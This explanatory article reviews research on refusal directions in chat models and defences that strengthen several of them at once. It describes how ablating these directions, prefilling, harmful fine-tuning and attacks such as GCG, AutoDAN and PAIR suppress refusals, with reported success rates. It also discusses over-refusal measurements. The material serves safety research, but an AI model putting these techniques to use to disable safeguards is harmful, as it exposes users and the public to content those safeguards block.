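# Defending language models against jailbreaks by strengthening several refusal directions at once

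## How refusal directions are found and tested

A chat model is a large language model (a program that predicts text one token, or word fragment, at a time) that developers have trained further to converse, follow instructions and decline requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets the model to comply with those requests anyway. Since 2024, researchers have linked refusal to particular directions in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt, and found that many jailbreaks work by weakening the same direction. Some have designed defences that build or protect several refusal directions together, so that the model still refuses when an attack suppresses one of them. Researchers don't yet know how much the additional directions contribute.

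Before safety training, a model has only learned to continue text, and it will often continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers usually correct this in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it imitates example answers, including refusals. Preference-based training then makes answers that people rate highly more likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers began the base model's answers with a stock refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Much of the effect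 of safety training therefore seems to be to make a few opening words likely after a harmful request. Refusal directions are one explanation of how this happens inside the model.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in the models discussed here. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 18 in a small model and 80 in a large one. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called the MLP processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation, written h below.

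A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. Every activation has a component along any given direction, which is a single number measuring how far the activation extends that way. Researchers had already found directions that track truth, sentiment and other properties of text, so it was natural to look for one that tracks refusal.

### The difference in means

The usual way to estimate a refusal direction is to run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

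r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful prompts give (10, 5) and (0, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (5, 0) and (−1, 4), with mean (2, 2). The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector in the same direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The mean harmful activation has a component of 7.8 along r̂, and the mean harmless activation has a component of 2.8.

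Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used 128 prompts of each kind and took activations from the tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, which gave a candidate vector for every layer and token position. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose one vector per model, based on its effect on refusal and how little its removal disturbed answers to harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the first word of a refusal.

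Averaging is crude, but it gave consistent estimates in one test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied it to a different behaviour, the tendency of answers to derail, and fitted the direction separately on two halves of a small data set. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A more elaborate method based on regression gave estimates with a similarity of only 0.29 on the same halves.

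### Addition and ablation

The difference between the two averages is only a correlation, because harmful prompts might differ from harmless ones along r for reasons unrelated to whether the model refuses. Two interventions test whether r affects refusal.

The first adds the vector to the activations of a harmless prompt while the model runs:

h′ = h + r

The harmless activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r̂. Adding r = (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which has a component of 8, about where the harmful prompts lie. If the model then refuses a harmless request, adding r is enough to trigger refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports refusal directions beyond the first, multiplies the unit vector by an adjustable factor so that an experimenter can set how much of it to add.

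The second, ablation, subtracts from h its projection on the unit vector:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The harmful activation (10, 5) has a component of 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3), whose component along r̂ is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The part of the activation perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged. If the model now complies with a request it would have declined, its refusal depended on that direction. Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it came from, but ablated it at every layer and token position so that no later part of the network could reintroduce it.

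Ablation is a crude intervention. In the example it sets the component to zero, well below the harmless average of 2.8, and almost any change to a model's activations will alter its output somehow. Removing a random direction provides a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, this changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study survived, whereas removing the fitted direction suppressed most of it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats both interventions more cautiously, as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal rather than proof that it mediates refusal.

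### What the 2024 study found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating one direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models began giving unsafe answers. Adding the direction increased refusals of 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

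An ablation that broke the model would also stop it from refusing, so the researchers tested the model's other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions involve conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are similar to topics that models refuse to discuss.

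The effect was less uniform than the title suggests. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction permanently removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it gave harmful answers to 22.6%. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without, 79.2% with). The researchers did not determine why the model families differ, though further tests suggested that the content of the system prompt did not fully explain it. At least in Llama-2, then, something besides the removed direction could still produce refusals.

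The researchers also described their study as an existence proof, and said that their method of extracting the direction relied on several heuristics and was probably not the best available. The findings might not carry over to larger or proprietary models. The researchers also did not know what the direction means. "Refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector may well represent something like harm or danger, or nothing that is easy to name.

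### Three kinds of access

Whether such a weak point matters in practice depends on what an attacker can access. The most limited attacker can only send prompts to a model that a company runs on its own machines, where the model is seldom the only barrier. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) distinguishes system-level defences, such as input and output filters, from model-level defences, which change the model itself. Defences built on refusal directions are mostly model-level.

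Four prompt attacks recur in later tests. GCG uses a model's gradients, the signals normally used to train it, to search for text to append to a request. AutoDAN runs an evolutionary search over prompts, favouring those that make a harmful answer more likely. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request based on the target's replies. Human-written templates disguise the request, for example as role-play. Only GCG and AutoDAN need access to a model's internals (Coalson and Hong, 2026, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*). But all four attacks end up as plain text, so an attacker can develop one on an open model and send it to a closed one.

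A second kind of attacker uses prefilling, which means supplying the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique to developers as a way to set the format of an answer, though Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept it, according to Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone who runs an open model can still use it. Prefilling is effective because refusal depends so much on the opening words. Qi and colleagues saw attack success climb from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more of a harmful answer. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening helps only up to a point. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models with that training refused about 40% of the time once 500 tokens of a harmful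 answer were in place.

Attackers with access to the weights have the most power, because they can ablate directions at will or retrain the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Ablation is in one respect a harsher test of a defence than any prompt. A prompt may reduce a direction's component, but only someone with access to the model's internals can hold it at zero in every layer. A defence that fails under ablation could therefore still stop most prompts, and one that passes could still fail against a prompt that works some other way.

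### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually another language model, finds the answer harmful. Mazeika and colleagues tried to standardise the procedure with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a judge model that many later studies adopted. They had found that changing the number of tokens the target model may generate could shift reported success by up to 30%.

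How successes are counted matters at least as much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three common measures: average success over all attempts at a request, success in any one of N attempts, and success of any one of several attack variants. These measures can give very different results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison on Llama-2 13B in which a new attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The new attack had drawn 392 answers per request, and GCG had drawn one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

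Errors by the automated judge can also distort measured attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each can still report failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts failures in the first and undercounts them in the second. Real judges may be less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on attacked outputs. On samples balanced so that guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for unmodified harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and 58% for the same requests to a larger Gemma model. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Even so, small differences in attack success between two defences deserve little trust. The study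 did not cover defended models, whose altered style of answering could cause more judging errors.

Attack success also has to be measured alongside over-refusal, because a model that declines everything scores a perfect zero. *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts the usual definition of over-refusal, which is declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. The most common test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama-2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

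Researchers need to label refusal and harm separately, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful. Its answer may be gibberish, for instance, and a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" will not detect that. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported one score for refusal phrases and another for harmful content, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does the same.

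Making a model reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject harmless prompts that resemble them, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes. Coalson and Hong gave Llama3-8B additional conventional refusal training, and average success across six attacks dropped from 10.9% to 2.2%. However, the share of 50 safe XSTest questions that the model answered also dropped, from 98% to 26%. On 1,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca data set, the share dropped only from 98.9% to 96.8%, so a study that measured over-refusal on ordinary requests alone would have missed nearly all of the increase.

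## Several directions that can each control refusal

Arditi and colleagues scored many candidate vectors and kept the best one for each model, so their study did not show whether very different vectors would have worked as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other vectors that control refusal in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found several in every model, including some perpendicular to the difference in means.

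A model with five refusal directions may not be able to refuse with only one of them intact. That depends on how the model combines them, which most of the study's tests were not designed to measure.

### Searching for a direction with gradients

With the difference in means, researchers compute a vector first and learn only afterwards whether it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues worked the other way round. They specified what a refusal direction should do, started from a random vector, and adjusted it until it did that, without changing the model's weights. At each step, the gradient shows how a small change to each entry of the vector would affect a total error, called the loss. The loss has three parts, each with an adjustable weight:

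L = λ₁ L_ablation + λ₂ L_addition + λ₃ L_retain

The ablation loss is low when the model answers harmful requests with the direction removed, and the addition loss is low when it refuses harmless requests with the direction added. The retain loss, which penalizes side effects, is low when ablation barely changes the model's token probabilities on harmless requests. The method is not specific to refusal, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adapts the same three losses to find directions that control whether a model judges a statement to be true.

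A direction can be good at triggering refusal even if the model still refuses most of the time without it. In Llama 3 8B, attack success stayed above 80% across a wide range of balances between the ablation and addition losses. But when the researchers dropped the ablation loss and searched only for a vector that triggers refusal, removing that vector gave an attack success rate of just 20%.

The new directions were about as effective at removing refusal as the old difference-in-means directions. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, average attack success across the seven models was 72% after ablating either kind of direction, and the two kinds differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in any one model. Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction, which the search had not trained for, gave attack success of 70% for the new directions and 66% for the difference-in-means directions.

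The clearer improvement was smaller side effects. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 47.8 with the difference in means ablated, and 51.4 with the new direction ablated. Across all the models, the new directions reduced the drop in this score by about 40%. The difference in means also offers fewer usable vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a vector that triggered refusal with acceptably small side effects.

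The search still depends on the older method for its training targets. These are example answers and example refusals, which the researchers generated by ablating or adding the difference-in-means vector. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce the effects of that vector. The researchers list this as a limitation because it may have kept the search from finding directions that work in a fundamentally different way.

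### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions. They optimised a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, called a basis, so that every positive mixture of them would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

The λs here are mixing amounts, unrelated to the loss weights above. The set of all such mixtures is a refusal cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an eighth of three-dimensional space. The researchers excluded negative amounts because adding a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so its size is measured by its dimension, N.

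During training, the researchers computed the three losses on the basis vectors and on random mixtures of them. They included the basis vectors because these lie at the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first. To test a finished cone, they sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one separately, and measured attack success.

The researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but a five-dimensional cone need not have five basis vectors that each control refusal well. When no candidate basis met that standard, they kept the one whose mixtures worked best. In the Qwen2.5 family, the weakest sampled directions got markedly worse as dimensions were added at every model size, and faster in the smaller models. Performance in Gemma 2 2B dropped sharply at the fifth dimension.

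The researchers suggest that larger models support larger cones because their activations have more dimensions. Qwen2.5 14B has 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers four models from one family, which also differ in other ways.

Triggering refusal was easier than suppressing it. Nearly all directions sampled from the Qwen2.5 cones made the models refuse harmless requests, even in high-dimensional cones where ablating many of the same directions suppressed refusal poorly.

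A further experiment tested whether the directions in a cone have different effects. For each harmful request to Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled several directions from the model's four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best. For comparison, they ablated a single direction and generated the same number of answers with random variation. The cone gave higher attack success with few samples, which suggests that some directions work on requests where others fail. The advantage faded with many samples because random variation alone eventually produced a harmful answer to most of the requests that could yield one.

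### Perpendicular and independent directions

Even if two directions r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation can change the component along r in later layers. The removal leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer. But later layers may add to the component along r when v is present, so removing v at layer 10 may make the component along r smaller at layer 20.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular refusal directions act independently in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two were linked through the network's computations despite being perpendicular. The researchers found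 similar links in other models.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write h for the activation at some layer in a normal run, and h₋ᵥ for the activation at the same layer when v is ablated throughout the network. Directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos(h, u) = cos(h₋ᵥ, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵤ, v)

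Two directions are independent if removing one doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other. No trained vector will satisfy this exactly, so the researchers added a fourth loss that penalised changes in cosine similarity over the first 90% of the layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other, and ablating the new direction still suppressed some refusals.

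The researchers repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of all the earlier ones. They found several directions that, ablated individually, had far more effect than a random vector, but attack success was lower for directions found later. The model may have only a few such directions, or each added requirement may have made the search harder. When the researchers ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each addition and, with four ablated, exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such improvement.

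Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms. The combined ablation supports the view that each direction contributes something the others don't. But representational independence concerns how strongly a direction is present in the activations, and a model can still need two representationally independent directions to refuse.

### A toy example

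Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, x₁ and x₂. A harmful prompt gives (1, 1) and a harmless prompt gives (0, 0). One version of the model refuses if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 (the sum rule), and another refuses if either entry exceeds 0.8 (the either-or rule).

| Intervention | Activation | Sum rule | Either-or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, unchanged | (1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
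| Harmless prompt, unchanged | (0, 0) | answers | answers |
| Harmless prompt, 2 added along x₁ | (2, 0) | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless prompt, 2 added along x₂ | (0, 2) | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, x₁ removed | (0, 1) | answers | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, x₂ removed | (1, 0) | answers | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, both removed | (0, 0) | answers | answers |

Adding either direction triggers refusal under both the sum rule and the either-or rule, so only removing a direction can distinguish the two models. Removing either one ends refusal under the sum rule, but under the either-or rule the remaining direction can still trigger it.

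The model with the sum rule also has a two-dimensional refusal cone. For example, adding 2 units of the mixture (0.6, 0.8) to the harmless prompt gives (1.2, 1.6), whose sum of 2.8 triggers refusal. Removing the mixture from the harmful prompt leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose sum of 0.04 is too low to trigger refusal. The same holds for every other positive mixture of the two axes. Removing (1, −1), which lies outside the cone, changes nothing because the harmful prompt has no component along it. Yet refusal in this model depends on a single number, the sum. The two axes are also independent, in that removing x₁ leaves x₂ at 1. (The cosine similarity with x₂ does rise because the vector gets shorter, but this effect is small in activations with thousands of entries.) A refusal cone with independent axes can therefore exist in a model that has no backup.

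Combined ablation can't distinguish the two rules either. Suppose a more blatant request gives (2, 2). Under the sum rule, the model still refuses after losing x₁, because 2 exceeds 1.5, and answers only after losing x₂ as well. Over a mixture of mild and blatant requests, attack success would rise with each direction removed, as it did in Gemma 2 2B, even though the model has only one trigger, which blatant requests exceed by some margin. That margin helps a defender, but an attack that pushes x₁ down to −1 would eliminate it, since −1 + 2 is 1, which is below 1.5. Under the either-or rule, no reduction in x₁ alone could stop the refusal.

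Even the either-or model can fail when a single direction is removed. Its difference in means is (1, 1), and removing that direction from the harmful prompt takes away both entries. When two triggers always rise together, removing their shared direction can disable both, and a test that removes the triggers one at a time could miss this.

### How real models behave when they lose a direction

The ablation loss favors directions whose removal makes the model comply. If the model complies when b₁ is removed and b₂ is left intact, then b₂ has failed as a backup for b₁, at least on those requests. Each direction in a cone is therefore a weak point if ablating it alone makes the model comply. Coalson and Hong interpret the extra directions in ordinary models similarly. When they ablated only the difference-in-means direction in four models, attack success rose sharply, and they concluded that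 any redundancy among the directions was not functional.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examined how many directions must be used at once to control refusal reliably, testing sets of one, two, three and five in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough both to trigger refusals and to suppress refusals of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. These results are compatible with the five-dimensional cones, because a cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that each work alone, while Wang and colleagues measured how many must be used together. The model with the sum rule, for example, would have a two-dimensional cone but need only one direction for control.

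However, even five directions did not fully control refusals unrelated to safety, where an instruction in the prompt tells the model to decline everything. A blanket instruction to refuse is useless as a defence, but the result suggests that these models can refuse through mechanisms that the safety directions don't cover.

There is also a mathematical reason why different vectors might have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to an activation don't affect the output of later layers, at least to a first approximation. Adding any such change to a steering vector gives a new vector with the same effect on the output. In the toy model with the sum rule, (2, 0) and (0, 2) differ by (2, −2), which leaves the sum unchanged.

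Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made a negligible difference to the measured trait on average. Two extraction methods also gave similar results, even for a pair of sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), though this might mean that neither vector had much effect. The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiments, but it applies most directly to addition. Ablation and independence are stricter tests, so the argument doesn't rule out the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* does study refusal, and it reports that adding distinct directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses.

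Some larger models are harder to explain with a single trigger. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested Qwen2.5 7B and four Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. Removing the difference in means gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% |
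| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% |

The two largest models kept refusing nearly everything. Reasoning can't fully explain this, since the smaller Qwen3 models also reason. Winninger also reran the cone search on every model except the 14B. Removing five directions rather than one raised attack success by only 3 to 11 percentage points, to 34% on the 8B model. With five directions found by a different extraction method, removing them all raised attack success to 73% on the 8B model but only 19% on the 14B. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model.

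Qwen3 8B seems to have some spare capacity to refuse, though this may be a wide margin rather than a set of separate triggers. When Winninger added the five directions one at a time, only the main one triggered refusal reliably. The second did so for some prompts before the output turned to nonsense, and the others had little or no effect. The study is small and mostly covers one model family, and Winninger considers the difficulty of measuring refusal its main problem. Its results are still a reason not to assume that every model stops refusing when it loses one direction.

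### Implications for defence

The work of Wollschläger and colleagues gives defenders good reason to monitor and protect more than the difference in means, because an attack could suppress refusal through another direction while barely affecting that one. Input text can also weaken such a direction, so an attacker doesn't have to edit the activations directly. The researchers used GCG, which needs the model's gradients, to search for text that would both elicit a compliant opening and weaken one of the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B. The text weakened the direction, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, about the same as when the researchers ablated the direction themselves. The weakened direction may not account for all of those successes, because the search also rewarded a compliant opening.

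The study didn't test any defended model, so it can't show how much protection a single-direction defence would lose to such an attack. Training a model to withstand the loss of one direction might also strengthen others. The search may have missed some refusal directions, so a defender who protects every direction it found may still leave others unprotected.

Finding several directions that can each trigger refusal does not show that a model will still refuse after directions are removed. Coalson and Hong, whose training method includes the gradient search, trained two versions of Llama3-8B that each had several such directions. When they removed ten directions from each version, attack success rose to 97% in one and to 1% in the other.

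## Why different refusal directions may act as one control

Chat models decline requests for many reasons. A request may be harmful, need a camera or bank account that the model doesn't have, or refer to text the user forgot to paste in. If each kind of refusal had its own control, a defender could strengthen several and an attacker would have to weaken them all. Joad and colleagues found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that adding any of them changes a model's behaviour in nearly the same way. This is the main reason to expect little from strengthening extra directions, at least in models with ordinary training.

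### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Seven sets concern safety, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, and the XSTest questions used to measure over-refusal. The other four contain requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil because they leave out necessary information, need abilities it lacks, have no determinate answer, or treat it as a person. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

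The refusal directions were distinct. In Gemma, redrawing the prompts for one set barely changed its direction, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Directions from different sets were less similar, with a median of 0.57 and many values between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincided (0.92), while those for XSTest and incomplete requests were unrelated (−0.06).

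The researchers then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%.

A push that strong would hide most differences between directions, so a sweep over weaker settings is more informative. Six of the directions each made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless prompts at one of the strengths tested. At those settings, all six made it refuse 95% to 100% of harmful prompts. The directions for crime, hate speech and XSTest did this at a strength of 30, and three of the non-safety directions did it at 60. However, Gemma already refused about nine in ten harmful prompts at the weakest setting, so no direction could do much better than another.

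The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. For example, a model steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person was asked how to steal money from an old lady, and it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. A judge model classified 25 responses per direction. In Gemma, every refusal under that direction cited the model's own limits, and every refusal under the direction for unqualified advice cited safety or ethics. Llama's reasons matched the directions less closely, and its most common reason under the "person" direction was safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals due to missing knowledge. Adding either a knowledge direction or a safety direction generally made refusal more common, though the size of the increase varied between model families.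 In a matched pair of prompts, it also changed the stated reason.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on 47 prompts per set, all of which it had previously refused. After the ablation, Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety set, but 34% to 45% in each of the other four. More than half of the non-safety refusals had therefore depended on the safety direction too, while the rest could occur without it. The results for Llama and Qwen were less regular. Llama, for example, still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety set. The researchers chose the prompts because Gemma had refused them, so these figures don't show how much the ablation changed Llama's and Qwen's refusal rates.

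The separation was sharper when Wang and colleagues used a blanket instruction to produce refusals. Ablating directions extracted from harmful prompts did little to suppress these refusals.

### Why addition and removal can disagree

The prompts used to fit a direction mattered far more for ablation than for addition. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction fitted on any single set, Gemma's refusals on a mixed pool of 227 prompts fell by at most 14%. Removing a direction fitted on short, plainly refused questions from across the sets reduced refusals by 79% on average. Testing only the single-set directions could have made it look as if Gemma had many backup refusal directions.

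A simplified model shows how this can happen with a single control. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever the activation's component along some unit vector w exceeds a threshold. Let v be another unit vector, with a cosine similarity of c to w. Adding α units of v to an activation h changes the component along w by αc:

w · (h + αv) = w · h + αc

Any direction v with a positive similarity c will trigger refusal if its strength α is large enough. A direction with half the similarity needs twice the strength, which would fit the strengths of 30 and 60 in Gemma. Using two directions together adds α₁c₁ + α₂c₂, and a greater strength along either one alone could give the same total.

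Ablation depends on c differently. If a harmful prompt's activation lies along w and has length s, removing v leaves a component of

s(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, 75% of the component remains, and the model may well keep refusing. With c = 0.9, only 19% remains. A model could therefore keep refusing when many refusal directions are removed one at a time, even if its refusals depend entirely on w.

Real networks are more complicated, and the non-safety refusals that remained in Gemma suggest at least one further control. But the calculation shows that a model can still refuse after losing a direction that can trigger refusal, even if it has only one control. The removed direction may have been a poor estimate of the one that controls refusal.

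### Shared features and shared pathways

Joad and colleagues looked for a common component with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many dictionary entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will correspond to something recognisable.

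The dictionaries had 16,384 latents per layer. For each set of prompts, the researchers ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. In each of three layers, all 11 sets shared between 878 and 893 of their top 1,000 latents. Other latents appeared in only some of the lists and tended to match a subject or style, such as legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a reusable core and a tail of specialised features, and that each refusal direction mixes these in different proportions.

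The researchers also built steering directions from just ten of each set's top latents. As before, adding these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, whereas random latents had weaker and less regular effects. This is better evidence for a shared core than the overlap counts, which are probably inflated because ten of the 11 sets drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. It is also unclear what the core represents. When they used GPT-4 to label the latents, it gave one latent the label "Malware and doxxing requests" on one data set and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on another.

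Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector takes effect in the network after it is added. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors learned through training. The three had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers estimated how much of its effect passed through each connection between later components of the model, then looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce 85% of the effect. For the difference-in-means vector, that set contained about a tenth of the connections.

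These sets overlapped by roughly 90% or more between vectors. A set found with one vector also worked for the others, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. The vectors shared a small group of important entries and differed mostly in entries that hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

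A defender who added all three vectors at that layer would be acting on largely the same mechanism three times. However, Cheng and colleagues compared only vectors added at the same layer, so the result may not extend to directions that act at different layers.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

The directions discussed so far come from comparing prompts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, instead compared a model before and after additional safety training to see which directions the training changed. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they call Llama 3 8B in the abstract. The model already had safety training, but many jailbreaks still worked on it.

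The researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass over 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples, with many of the harmful ones written as jailbreaks. They trained one version on supervised examples and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. According to the appendix, the supervised version learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, which is a narrower task than writing a refusal.

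For each layer, Pan and colleagues took the activation x of each prompt before fine-tuning and fitted the linear formula that best predicted the activation afterwards:

x_after ≈ Wx + b

If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix W − I is therefore the part of the change that depends on the input. The researchers analyzed W − I using singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix into perpendicular input directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts on each. They called the top-ranked direction the dominant direction.

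In later layers, the dominant direction predicted whether the supervised model would refuse about as well as a conventional refusal direction. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated that model's ability to refuse.

The smaller directions mostly responded to the style of a prompt. At layer 14, one was most active on words that set up a hypothetical or fictional scene, and it worked against the later dominant direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with a demand for a cheerful, compliant opening, as PAIR prompts typically do. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts but didn't change how it handled other attacks.

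Pan and colleagues also traced how directions in one layer contribute to those in later layers. The dominant direction at layer 14 contributed nearly five times as much to its counterpart at layer 25 as any of these three smaller directions did. But when the researchers suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one alone, the model refused less often. The suppression also moved the activations further from those of harmless prompts, so it did not simply make harmful prompts resemble harmless ones.

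On this account, extra directions can help a model recognise more kinds of attack, but they all trigger refusal through the same mechanism. They also respond to wording that an attacker can change. Pan and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests to avoid the words that had contributed most to refusal. After fine-tuning on 160 examples of each attack, the model still let through 30% of these rephrased requests, compared with at most 5% for four other attacks.

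### Steering at run time, with and without a gate

A defender can add a refusal direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The evidence above suggests that adding several directions would do little more than adding one more strongly, and would cause the same over-refusal. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that directions beyond the first brought little improvement.

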